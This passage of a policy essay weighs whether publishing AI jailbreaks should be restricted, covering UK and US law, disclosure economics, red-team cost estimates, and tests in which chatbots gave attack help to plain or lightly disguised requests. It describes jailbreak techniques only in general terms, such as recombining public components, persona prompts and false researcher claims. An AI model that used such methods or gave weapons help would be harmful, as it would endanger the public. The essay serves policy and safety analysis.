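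It is less clear whether jailbreaking a model is itself a computer crime. Section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 forbids unauthorised access to programs or data. A prosecutor could argue that a developer authorises customers to use its model but not to obtain answers that its safeguards block. The customer would reply that sending text to a chatbot is exactly what the developer allowed. If a court agreed with the prosecutor, every working jailbreak could count as a hacking tool, and section 3A would come close to a general ban on supplying them. A court should be reluctant to reach that result under a law that Parliament passed to deal with hacking.

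### Child-abuse manuals and AI images

The closest British precedent for a ban on misuse instructions is section 69 of the Serious Crime Act 2015, which makes it an offence to possess a "paedophile manual". The offence depends on what the manual contains, and the prosecution need not show that the owner planned to abuse a child. Anyone who publishes such a manual will normally also possess it.

Section 69 of the 2015 Act probably did not cover guides to making abuse images with AI, although making or possessing the images was already illegal. The section covered advice on taking abuse photographs but excluded "pseudo-photographs", the legal term for images that only appear to be photographs. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says that an AI-generated abuse image would most likely count as a pseudo-photograph.

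Section 75 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* closes the gap by adding advice about "creating CSA [child sexual abuse] images". The new definition includes pseudo-photographs as well as prohibited drawings and other non-photographic images. The offence applies to "any item", so it can cover the one-page guides that the Internet Watch Foundation has found in circulation as well as long manuals. It makes no difference whether the guide includes a jailbreak. Section 76 creates a similar offence in Scotland, also with a maximum sentence of three years.

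Section 72 creates a separate offence for image-generating tools. The government says the offence is aimed at offenders who adapt AI models to produce abuse images, for example by training them on existing abuse images or pictures of a particular child, and will not criminalise AI developers.

But section 72 is worded more broadly than that description. It covers a "thing" made or adapted for creating abuse images or "facilitating" their creation, and a thing includes "information in electronic form". A prompt written to get an ordinary image model to produce abuse images seems to fit. If so, this may be the first British offence that clearly covers some jailbreak prompts themselves, and a person who published one could face up to five years in prison. A court might read the section more narrowly because Parliament was mainly concerned with adapted models. A universal jailbreak written for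 other purposes would probably not qualify, even if it also unblocked abuse images.

Websites that store a tool for their users do not commit the offence if they were unaware of it and remove it promptly once they know. Section 77 targets people who run or moderate a service and intend to facilitate child sexual abuse. They could face up to ten years in prison.

### The testing defence

A developer that tests whether its model will make abuse images risks committing a crime, because the test produces an illegal image if the safeguards fail. In a memorandum published by the UK Parliament, the government argued that developers therefore could not tell when their safeguards failed or whether their fixes worked.

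The Act lets ministers make regulations that protect authorised testers. Ministers announced the plan in November 2025, and the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that it would let technology companies and child-safety charities test models before release. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) describes a defence that also covers tests for extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

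The testing defence protects only people whom the government has authorised. An independent researcher charged under the image-tool offence could say that the work was meant to prevent crime, but would have to prove it. Section 58, by contrast, does not require academics to get permission in advance. The difference is justifiable, because every successful test creates another abuse image, possibly of a real child. But it makes safeguards hardest for outsiders to check in the area where Parliament has been strictest about guides.

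According to a government summary, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also makes it an offence to make, adapt or supply "nudification" tools, which create fake intimate images of real people. In October the Home Office published guidance for police on these offences, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).

### Which parts of the new Act are in force

The Act became law on April 29, 2026, but most of it takes effect in stages. Only some provisions started on June 29, according to the law firm DWF's briefing on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. On August 25, the official text still marked the extension of the manual offence, the image-tool offence and the offence of running abuse sites as not in force.

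Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a UK minister chooses when sections 72 and 75 take effect, and authorities in Scotland and Northern Ireland choose the start dates for their own image-tool offences. None of these offences can apply to conduct before its start date. The UK government made further commencement regulations in the autumn, so anyone relying on one of these offences should check whether it is in force.

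### The Volkswagen injunction

English courts can also stop a publication that is not a crime. In 2013 Flavio Garcia of the University of Birmingham and Roel Verdult and Barış Ege of Radboud University in the Netherlands were due to present a paper at a security conference in Washington. They had found weaknesses in Megamos Crypto, a system that stops a car from starting unless it detects the right chip in the key. Volkswagen and several other manufacturers used it.

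The researchers had worked out the system's secret algorithm from a program on sale online. They had warned the chip's manufacturer months before the conference. Volkswagen asked them to leave the algorithm out of the paper and, when they refused, sued them in the High Court in London for misusing confidential information.

In June 2013 Mr Justice Birss temporarily barred the researchers from publishing the algorithm. He thought the program's makers had probably obtained it improperly and that the researchers should have realised this. He accepted that academic free speech was very valuable, but gave more weight to the risk that criminals would use the paper to steal cars.

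The paper appeared in August 2015, after the two sides agreed to remove one sentence. The injunction had therefore delayed the research by two years to protect that sentence, whereas the American order against the MIT students lasted only ten days. The removed sentence may have been the most useful one to a thief, but the parties could perhaps have reached the same agreement much sooner.

*Volkswagen v Garcia* would not help a developer much against most jailbreakers. Someone who finds a jailbreak by talking to a public chatbot has not used the developer's secret information, though the developer might try to enforce its terms of service. A researcher who has joined a bug bounty with a secrecy agreement is in a weaker position, because the developer could ask an English court to enforce the agreement and cite the case to show that judges will sometimes delay academic publications.

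### What Article 10 protects

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression, including the freedom to give and receive information. The Human Rights Act 1998 lets people rely on this right in British courts. Governments may restrict it if the restriction has a clear basis in law, serves a recognised aim such as public safety or preventing crime, and is necessary in a democratic society. In practice, a court asks whether the restriction is proportionate to the danger.

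British judges have less power than American judges to stop a ban. They must interpret an Act of Parliament compatibly with Article 10 if they can. If they can't, the higher courts may declare the Act incompatible, but it remains in force unless Parliament or ministers change it. A publisher who loses in the British courts can still complain to the European Court of Human Rights.

A British ban on working jailbreaks for mass-casualty weapons would therefore have a good chance of surviving a legal challenge. A ban on all jailbreak guides would be hard to defend as proportionate, since it would cover research and harmless jokes. Article 10 could also help defendants charged with the older offences, by giving judges a reason to read "reasonable excuse" generously or "unauthorised access" narrowly. *Brown* shows that this help is limited for someone who sells weapons instructions to the public.

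Under the Human Rights Act, a claimant who wants a court to block a publication temporarily must normally show that it is likely to win at trial. Volkswagen met that test. A developer that wanted to suppress a jailbreak would need a legal right to enforce, and embarrassment about a weak safeguard would not be enough.

### What platforms must do

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires social media sites, forums and search engines to assess the risk of illegal content and reduce it. Sites that host users' posts must take illegal content down quickly once they know about it. The Act's list of priority crimes includes terrorism and child sexual abuse, but not hacking.

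Under these rules, sites have to act on a jailbreak guide only if it amounts to an offence. A moderator may therefore have to judge whether a prompt's very nature is to help a terrorist. British courts disagreed on that question even over ordinary documents. Sites can also remove lawful guides under their own rules, and a cautious company may do so rather than risk a large fine. Such removals could affect research that no court has ruled illegal.

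Hall points out that the Act places duties on online services and does not deal with people who try to get round their safety measures. Posting a jailbreak is not an offence under the Act merely because the jailbreak defeats a filter.

The duties on child abuse material are becoming stricter. Platforms within the scheme must now register with the National Crime Agency and report abuse content they detect, according to Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency to receive CSEA reports*. IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the regulator, Ofcom, proposed tougher rules that also cover AI-generated material, with fines of up to 10 per cent of global revenue. The government announcement *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (DCMS, 2026) says platforms will have to remove offenders as soon as they share such material.

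These measures concentrate on images. Platforms often find abuse images by comparing uploads with a database of known ones, but this method can't detect a newly written guide. Someone has to report the guide, or the platform has to search for suspicious text and risk flagging the work of child-safety researchers.

### Three invented publications

In a first hypothetical case, a university team discovers why a class of safeguards fails, tells the developers, waits 60 days and publishes a paper explaining the failure without including a working prompt. The team's private records include a chatbot's instructions for making explosives.

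The paper is almost certainly lawful. It contains no weapons training and is not by its nature useful to terrorists, and the team does not intend or expect a particular crime. Section 58 could cover the private records, but the team has the academic research defence. The risk would increase if the team also released software that automatically gets models to write attack code, because section 3A has no research defence. The team would have to argue that it did not believe criminals were likely to use the software. If the project involved abuse images, the team would need authorisation or another defence before it began testing.

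The second publication is a post on a general AI forum, in which a hobbyist using a pseudonym shares a universal jailbreak for a current chatbot. The hobbyist includes the full prompt, boasts that it "works for everything" and mentions no crime.

Sections 54 and 58 probably do not apply, because the prompt contains no weapons information and has many uses. The prompt is not a terrorist publication, because readers would not think the author had posted it mainly to help terrorists. The Serious Crime Act is a greater risk. If the hobbyist wrote in a private message that people would "obviously" use the prompt to get bomb recipes, a prosecutor could use that as evidence of belief. Without such evidence, the boast shows only that misuse was possible.

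If the hobbyist had instead posted a prompt that only produced hacking code on a criminal forum, section 3A would be a realistic charge. If the prompt were for making abuse images, the post would fall under the extended manual offence and probably the image-tool offence, once they are in force. The hobbyist's claim to be testing the model would not be enough without proof.

The third publication is an extremist group's manual. It shows supporters how to jailbreak chatbots, gives example questions about explosives, and reproduces some of the answers. The group distributes it through a private channel.

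Reproducing the answers could amount to weapons training under section 54, which carries a possible life sentence. Readers who kept the manual could be guilty under section 58, and distributing it would be an offence under section 2 of the 2006 Act. The group's members would probably also be committing the offence of preparing for terrorism.

If the group removed the answers and left only a jailbreak copied from the hobbyist's post, section 58 would become harder to use, because it depends on the nature of the information. Section 2 would still apply, because a court looks at the whole publication and how the group distributes it, and readers could see that the group had supplied the jailbreak mainly to help with attacks. The same jailbreak could therefore be lawful on the AI forum and criminal in the extremist manual.

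### Where the gaps lie

The largest gap in the law concerns universal jailbreaks that people publish to show off. Such a jailbreak might give thousands of people access to weapons advice, but prosecutors would have to prove what the author believed readers would do with it. This is harder the more uses a jailbreak has, so publishing a universal one is harder to prosecute than publishing a narrow prompt for bomb-making.

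The law protects researchers unevenly. An academic has a clear defence under section 58 but none under section 3A. An independent tester who does the same work may not count as an academic, and a company employee may need government permission to test for abuse images. Prosecutors can decline to bring unreasonable cases, but researchers can't know in advance that they will.

The existing offences also do little about developers. Hall considered whether a developer might commit a crime by failing to prevent misuse or by leaving out safeguards. In a case about a man who started a fire with a cigarette, the courts held that a person who creates a danger may have to deal with it. But Hall found no precedent for applying that duty to software that helps people produce content, and he highly doubted that a court would do so.

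## Do published jailbreaks help attackers more than defenders?

No study directly answers whether attackers or defenders gain more from published jailbreaks. Courts would need to know this when reviewing a weapons ban. An American court would want evidence that published jailbreaks add to the danger, and a British court would ask whether the ban was proportionate to that danger. Existing evidence does show that attackers try public jailbreaks, that these work far better on some models than on others, and that people can often get dangerous advice without one. Whether a particular publication does net harm depends mainly on how fast the developer can block the method and whether attackers would have had it anyway.

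### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics also borrowed from that field, arguing that attackers would build such models regardless and that defenders had to study a threat to counter it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) warned that these arguments suit software flaws but may not suit AI research. It listed the factors that determine whether a publication causes more misuse than it prevents.

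How much a publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from each other, and on whether they can use it. A publication that contains everything needed for the harm helps more people than one that still requires money and expertise. Publication therefore makes the most difference to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Ready-made code extends the zone to beginners, and an insight that only a handful of scientists could have had extends it to experts.

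Defenders, too, may already have the knowledge or be unable to use it. How much publication helps them also depends on how many more people it leads to look for a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to spread. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, one building at a time. The owner of a website, by contrast, can change its code for every visitor at once.

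Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason was that AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are harder to fix than software. For example, criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and no software patch can remove people's trust in a familiar voice. Their framework deliberately leaves out the other benefits of open research, such as scientific progress, so publishing might still be worthwhile even when it makes misuse worse.

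### Applying the factors to jailbreaks

The framework predates ChatGPT and does not cover jailbreaks. They fall somewhere between a software bug and a cloned voice, because developers can often block a method but cannot always remove the underlying weakness. GAO's *Malicious Use Of Generative AI* (2025) concluded that no current system is immune to misuse and that safeguards need continuous development.

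| Factor | Publication does more harm if | Publication does less harm if |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' own knowledge | The method took months of specialist work to find | It combines tricks that already circulate |
| Skill needed | The author supplies a working prompt or tool | The author describes the weakness in general terms |
| What remains to be done | The model does most of the work | The user still needs materials, a laboratory or expertise |
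| Developer's own knowledge | The developer already has a private report and is acting on it | The developer ignored the report or had no way to receive one |
| Possibility of a fix | The method exploits an ability the model needs | A filter can block the method cheaply |
| Reach of the fix | The model is open-weight | The model is hosted |

Who benefits also depends on which parts of a jailbreak are published. Withholding the prompt hinders unskilled attackers more than it hinders the developer, who can receive it privately. But it also hinders smaller defenders, such as a university group without the time to rebuild the attack.

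Researchers often excuse a risky publication by saying that someone else would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse and tell researchers to ask what they would want the whole field to do. A legislature can follow that advice more easily than a single researcher can, because its rules apply to everyone in its territory. But a legislature does not govern forums abroad, so it still has to consider what people will publish there.

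### Attackers do try public jailbreaks

The most direct evidence comes from Google, which can see what people type into its chatbot Gemini. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) examined how government-backed hackers and propagandists used Gemini, and described their jailbreak attempts as basic and reliant on publicly available prompts. According to TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*, the hacking groups came from more than 20 countries, and none found a novel technique.

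Bitdefender's *Google Spotted Foreign Government Agents Using Gemini for Malicious Purposes* quotes Google as saying that attackers pasted in a public prompt and changed the final instruction, for example to ask for ransomware, and that Gemini gave a safety response. Fortune (2025) reports that one group tried several public prompts, hoping to get code for an attack that floods a website with traffic.

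Supporters of a ban can point out that published jailbreaks reached hostile governments' hackers, who might have been expected to develop their own. Opponents can reply that the prompts failed, perhaps because Google's engineers could read the same forums. Most of the misuse Google described did not involve a jailbreak, since the groups mainly wanted help with research, translation and ordinary programming.

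Google could count only the attempts it noticed. It would easily recognise a well-known jailbreak prompt, but it could miss a private one that worked and looked like normal use. Its evidence therefore probably overstates both how much attackers rely on public material and how often they fail.

The threat has changed since then. In November 2025, the Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG, 2025) reported that attackers had begun using malware that uses AI to change its own behaviour while it runs. In its May 2026 update, GTIG still reported state-linked groups trying to jailbreak models by giving them a persona. The newest report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), dated November 16, describes attackers increasingly moving past basic prompting to teams of autonomous AI agents. Those attackers still need a model that follows their instructions, but a prompt to paste into a chatbot is a smaller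 part of what they need.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) provides similar evidence about Claude. It describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud, weapons development and biological misuse. The attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, no case involved the more capable Fable or Mythos models. Stronger safeguards may have driven attackers elsewhere, but Fable 5 was available to the public for only about two months of that period. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so they cannot show how common any method is.

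### What it costs to break a leading model

FAR.AI, the non-profit that Adam Gleave heads, measured how much a determined amateur would have to spend to jailbreak an AI model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports the group's tests of four leading models under identical conditions. The researchers broke known jailbreaks into their basic components and built software that recombined them automatically. They then sent the models several hundred thousand prompts seeking help with chemical, biological, cyber and other attacks.

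FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. It calculated, for each model, how much an attacker using its software would spend to find one.

| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $24 for cyber attacks alone, $58 for one that worked in every area tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
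| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 if one exists |

Some of the jailbreaks that worked on the two weaker models were built from components found in public forums and code repositories. FAR.AI estimates that a person could find such material in about 15 minutes with an ordinary web search. Public techniques were therefore enough to break two of the four models but not the other two, at least within the limits of the tests.

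The prices understate the effort for most people because they assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, and building an equivalent takes skill. An expert would have less difficulty than the prices suggest. On some models, an experienced jailbreaker found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also held back some attacks, so the two stronger models may have weaknesses that the tests did not find.

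Based on these figures, the harm from publishing a jailbreak seems to depend heavily on the model. A working jailbreak for Grok 4.5 saves a reader with the right software about $58. One for Fable 5 would save the same reader more than $14,000, or give a less skilled reader something they could not have obtained at any price. Attackers can also choose the weakest model that is good enough for the task, so a Fable 5 jailbreak adds the most danger when they need an ability that Grok 4.5 lacks.

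The benefit to defenders varies in the opposite direction. FAR.AI says every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack that other developers already defend against, so the companies behind the weaker models would learn little from another published prompt. They might respond to embarrassment, but a public ranking can embarrass them without giving anyone a prompt to use.

### Attack advice without a jailbreak

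A jailbreak adds nothing if the model will answer a plain request. Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit that works against terrorist activity online, has twice tested whether models will do so. The pilot in summer 2026 covered 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and collected nearly 2,500 responses. The group's director, Adam Hadley, explains in the Combating Terrorism Center article that each test consisted of one question and one answer, with no jailbreak and no second attempt after a refusal.

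The models refused completely in 57 per cent of cases. In another 15 per cent, they began with a refusal or warning but then gave the information anyway. In the pilot, about a third of responses gave meaningful help, counting only help beyond what a web search would produce. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) also reports that the models refused about 80 per cent of questions on explosives but only about a third of those on edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and getting firearms.

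The researchers also asked the same questions with different stated purposes. The models complied 17 per cent of the time when the user openly wanted to cause harm, and 42 per cent of the time when the user claimed to be a researcher. That claim could be considered a very simple jailbreak, and a ban on guides would not remove it because nobody needs a guide to think of it.

In October 2026 the organisation published a larger test of more than 130 models, using hundreds of requests that someone plotting an attack might make. Three in five models failed. Some prompts openly stated the user's terrorist intentions, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026). Such a prompt doesn't disguise the request, so a model that answers it has either no safeguard or a very weak one.

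The "three in five" figure is a failure rate, not the share of questions that models answered. A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100, or if it gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. A model with a 1 per cent chance of giving such an answer to each of 100 questions would fail this part of the test about 63 per cent of the time, even though it refused almost everything. That standard is reasonable for weapons that could kill thousands, but it makes the failure rate a poor guide to how often an attacker would get help.

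The sample also included models with their safeguards already removed, all of which failed. The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, scored 97 before modification and about 3 afterwards. Tech Against Terrorism counted more than 29,000 repositories on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, that advertised uncensored or unprotected models. It found no evidence that terrorist or extremist groups had used the models it tested, apart from one extremist chatbot.

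Other tests had similar results. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN posed as 13-year-old boys planning shootings, assassinations and bombings, and found that eight of ten popular chatbots would help. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, describes tests in February 2026 by Alice, an AI safety testing company. Alice's testers imitated a lone individual asking about unconventional weapons, and ordinary conversation was often enough.

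According to an account on the House Homeland Security Committee website, researchers asked two models to plan an attack on a public celebration in Washington. The model with its safeguards intact refused, and the one without them gave step-by-step instructions.

All this weakens the case for banning jailbreak guides, but only for harms that poorly protected models can help with. If the strongest models are also the best protected, jailbreaking one may still provide help that asking a weaker model directly does not.

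### Whether the answers are good enough to use

A jailbroken model may answer a question without answering it correctly. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly et al., 2024) found that many tests greatly overstated how well jailbreaks worked because they counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success. The same jailbreaks did much worse when answers were judged on whether they were specific and useful. The paper also found that jailbreaks tended to make models less capable.

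In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy models lose when jailbroken. Bomb instructions are hard to check safely, so the researchers trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, for example in mathematics. They used eight jailbreaks to get past the refusals and marked the answers. All eight got answers from the models trained to refuse mathematics, but accuracy fell by as much as 92 per cent.

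Beginners gain the most from a published prompt but are the least able to spot a wrong answer, so this loss protects the public most against them. A mistake with explosives may kill the person following the instructions. But the loss varies between jailbreaks, and both studies used older models. A publisher who tests several methods and recommends the one that leaves the model's abilities intact removes much of this protection.

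In its pilot, Tech Against Terrorism found that some answers are accurate. The researchers compared each model's response with what a competent person could gather from public sources in a similar time. They also graded accuracy for responses about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond public information, and nine gave technically accurate material that someone could act on. The researchers asked plain questions without using a jailbreak, so no jailbreak could have made these answers less accurate.

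Someone who gets accurate instructions still has to carry them out. The GAO's investigators obtained attack plans but did not build anything, and nobody has published a test in which novices used a published jailbreak to carry out a dangerous laboratory task. Hadley thinks a chatbot may help a lonely extremist more by correcting small errors and encouraging him over a long conversation than by giving him any single set of instructions.

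### What disclosure did for software

Economists have measured some of these effects for software flaws. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) used records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus, and found that disclosure raised the chance of a vendor releasing a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half times. Vendors also released patches faster for more severe flaws. These results support Schneier's claim, which he made without figures, that publicity makes companies act.

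Attackers also respond to disclosure. In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (2006), Arora, Nandkumar and Telang studied attacks on decoy computers. On average, flaws with a published patch attracted more attacks than either secret flaws or public flaws without a patch. Releasing a patch for a previously unknown flaw led to a burst of attacks, probably because attackers could use the patch to find the flaw before many users had installed it. If the flaw was already public, releasing a patch reduced attacks. Secret flaws also attracted some attacks, which slowly increased over time.

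*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) combines the two effects in a mathematical model. A vendor usually patches later than is best for society, because its customers bear part of the harm from delay. The best policy in the model gives the vendor a protected period, but a shorter one than the vendor would choose.

The finding about pressure probably applies to AI companies, which also care about their reputations. The effect may differ in size, though, because the software data are about 20 years old and cover patches, which usually remove the flaw, whereas a quickly added filter may not.

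The burst of attacks after a patch should also be smaller for a hosted model, because users have nothing to install. But if one developer blocks a jailbreak and announces it, a similar burst could follow against rivals' models that don't yet block the same method.

### A worked example

Publishing a jailbreak can do more harm than reporting it privately, even if the developer fixes it sooner. As a hypothetical example, suppose a researcher privately reports a jailbreak for a hosted model. The developer takes 60 days to fix it, and in that time the few people who already know the method misuse it once a day between them, for a total of 60 times. If the researcher publishes the prompt instead, the developer fixes the problem in five days, but people misuse it 20 times a day, for a total of 100 times.

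Publication reduces total misuses only if the daily rate rises by a smaller factor than the ratio of the two repair times. In this example the ratio is 12 (60 ÷ 5) and the rate rises twentyfold, so publication leads to more misuses.

The result changes a great deal with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Misuses after a private report | Misuses after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 60 × 1 = 60 | 5 × 20 = 100 |
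| Publication speeds up the fix only two and a half times | 60 × 1 = 60 | 24 × 20 = 480 |
| The developer ignores the private report for a year | 365 × 1 = 365 | 5 × 20 = 100 |
| No fix exists, counted over a year | 365 × 1 = 365 | 365 × 20 = 7,300 |
| The fix stops 90 per cent of misuse, counted over a year | 60 × 1 + 305 × 0.1 = about 90 | 5 × 20 + 360 × 2 = 820 |
| Attackers find the method themselves on day 10 and share it widely | 10 × 1 + 50 × 20 = 1,010 | 5 × 20 = 100 |

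The second row uses the speed-up that Arora and colleagues found for software and assumes, for simplicity, that the chance of a fix is the same every day. The average wait then falls from 60 days to 24, so publication leads to fewer misuses only if the daily rate of misuse rises less than two and a half times. A twelvefold speed-up may be realistic for a company that has been ignoring reports, but it is optimistic for one that is already working on the problem.

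If no fix exists, as with copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded, publishing a jailbreak cannot shorten the time it remains dangerous, so any rise in misuse is a net loss. A partial fix helps, but publication leaves more people trying to exploit the remaining weakness.

With these numbers, publication leads to fewer misuses than a private report if attackers would have found and shared the method anyway before about day 58. This assumes that the method would have spread as widely as it does after publication. A criminal who finds a jailbreak and keeps it to himself may raise the rate only slightly above one misuse a day, in which case the private report still leads to fewer misuses.

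A researcher can also combine the two approaches by reporting privately and setting a firm publication date. If that got the fix in 30 days, there would be 30 misuses in total, fewer than in either version of the original example. The shorter protected period in the economists' model follows the same logic.

Counting misuses treats them all as equally bad, which makes sense for rude jokes or minor fraud but not for weapons. If each misuse of a weapons jailbreak had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing mass deaths, the 40 extra misuses in the original example would add about 0.4 percentage points to that risk. A government might consider this intolerable even if publication also put useful pressure on the developer.

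### What nobody has measured

The most important missing number is how many attackers learned a technique from a publication and could not have learned it elsewhere. Google saw hackers paste in public prompts but could not tell what they would have done without those prompts. Boko Haram's commanders learned in person, from trainers whose own sources are unknown. Tech Against Terrorism's tracker lists more than 30 cases, linked to over 70 deaths, in which AI gave operational help with a real plot or attack, but these totals do not show how many of the attackers needed a jailbreak.

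Police reports rarely supply the missing evidence. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026) opens with the arrest of a teenager in Montreal in late August. Police allege that he may have used AI to plan a school attack, but they have not released details. Hadley warns that prosecutions reflect conduct from months or years earlier and include only cases that lead to charges.

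Nobody has assembled records for jailbreaks like those Arora and colleagues used for software. Such records would show when each developer received a report, when the method became public, and when a fix took effect. Developers have most of this information. They could also search their logs for the exact wording of a published prompt and count how often it appeared in the weeks before and after publication, how often it worked, and what users asked for next. The search would miss paraphrased prompts and use of other companies' models, but even a rough count would be better evidence than either side has now.

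Researchers could go further by running an experiment in which they collect comparable jailbreaks, publish a random half, and report the rest privately. This would be irresponsible with jailbreaks that make a chatbot give weapons advice, but possible with ones that only make it swear. The results would at least show how quickly a published method spreads and how much faster developers respond to it than to one reported privately.

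## Can a rule tell a misuse guide from security research?

A legislature that wanted to restrict published jailbreaks would need a definition of a misuse guide that excludes security research, even if it had better evidence about who gains from publication. A criminal and a security tester may write the same prompt and try it on the same model. Governments ran into this problem when they tried to control spyware, and their first attempt also covered people who report security flaws.

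### How spyware controls reached bug reports

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries that coordinate export controls on weapons and on technology with both civilian and military uses. Its decisions have no legal force until a member country puts them into its own law, which then requires exporters to get a licence for the listed items.

In 2013, after the Arab Spring uprisings revealed that repressive governments were spying on dissidents with software from Western companies, Britain and France negotiated controls on such software. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) sets out the definition the Wassenaar group adopted. "Intrusion software" meant software designed or modified to avoid monitoring tools or defeat protective countermeasures. It also had to either extract data or change how a program runs so that it follows outside instructions. The controls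 applied to products that work with intrusion software and to the technology for developing it, but not to the intrusion software itself.

The negotiators were thinking of commercial spyware, but "technology" was broad enough to cover the code a researcher writes to demonstrate a flaw, because that code often has to defeat a protective countermeasure too. Sending it to a foreign software company could therefore require a licence. An early Just Security analysis warned that countries would struggle to regulate spyware such as FinFisher without also regulating information about vulnerabilities.

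In 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed going further by requiring licences for commercial products that test a network's defences, and potentially for any exploit that someone sent abroad or gave to a foreign national. The proposal had no exception for security research. Export rules generally exempt published information, so a researcher might have needed a licence to send an exploit privately to a foreign company as a warning, but not to publish it.

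The department withdrew the proposal after security companies, researchers and EFF objected. The United States failed to get narrower language from the other members in 2016, but succeeded in December 2017. The members made three main changes:

- The control on software now covers only products specially designed for "command and control" of intrusion software, instead of anything designed to operate or communicate with it.
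- Software that carries out updates authorised by a system's owner or operator is exempt.
- The controls on development technology no longer apply to vulnerability disclosure or to responding to cyber incidents.

Katie Moussouris, who advised the US delegation, recalls on Luta Security's website that the 2013 wording threatened catastrophic delays for defenders, and she compares it with the order against Fable 5. The 2017 changes fixed the worst problem, but Hinck notes that they kept the broad definition of intrusion software. A legitimate tool could still fall under the controls if its owner used it for something other than disclosure or incident response. More than four years later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) still had to address how the US controls treat technology exported for vulnerability disclosure.

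A statute that defined a jailbreak guide by its function would repeat the 2013 mistake, because every jailbreak, including those a developer's own testers write, defeats a protective countermeasure. Copying the 2017 exemption would protect a researcher who sends a jailbreak to the developer, but it would not settle which publications are lawful.

### Is jailbreaking a model a computer crime?

Researchers also need to know whether they may look for jailbreaks at all. The CFAA, the US anti-hacking law, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) warned that a researcher might violate it merely by testing a system in ways its terms of service prohibit.

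The Supreme Court removed much of that risk a year later in *Van Buren v. United States*. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had searched a licence-plate database in return for money, against his department's policy. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database. As *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) explains, people with access to a computer system do not break the act just by using the system in ways its owner dislikes. The Court did not decide whether only technical barriers count as limits on access.

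A jailbreaker usually has a valid account and types into the box that the developer provides. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) calls it a stretch to treat this as hacking, because the user neither bypasses restrictions in the code nor fakes a password. It says the same of people who retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards, because the developer has already given them the whole model. Kilovaty, by contrast, thinks some ways of manipulating a model with prompts may already break federal law. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, citing Kendra Albert and colleagues, calls the application of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to attacks on AI a significant open question.

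A developer could argue that its filter is a technical barrier and that a jailbreaker bypasses it. But it is hard to identify what the filter blocks access to, because Van Buren's case was about access to stored information, and a jailbroken chatbot usually writes a new answer. The developer would have a much stronger case if a prompt made an AI agent open another customer's files.

*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) quotes a 2022 Justice Department policy that tells federal prosecutors to decline cases in which the defendant intended and carried out good-faith security research. Companies can still sue under the CFAA, and the policy may not cover a researcher who tests a model for racial bias, because biased answers are not obviously a security flaw.

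### The OpenEvidence lawsuits

OpenEvidence, which makes an AI assistant for doctors, brought three lawsuits in 2025 that treated prompting as a form of hacking. In February it sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, alleging that Pathway had used stolen credentials and dozens of "prompt injection" attacks, which are inputs worded to make a model disregard its instructions. According to OpenEvidence, Pathway was after trade secrets, mainly the system prompt, the hidden instructions that tell OpenEvidence's chatbot how to behave.

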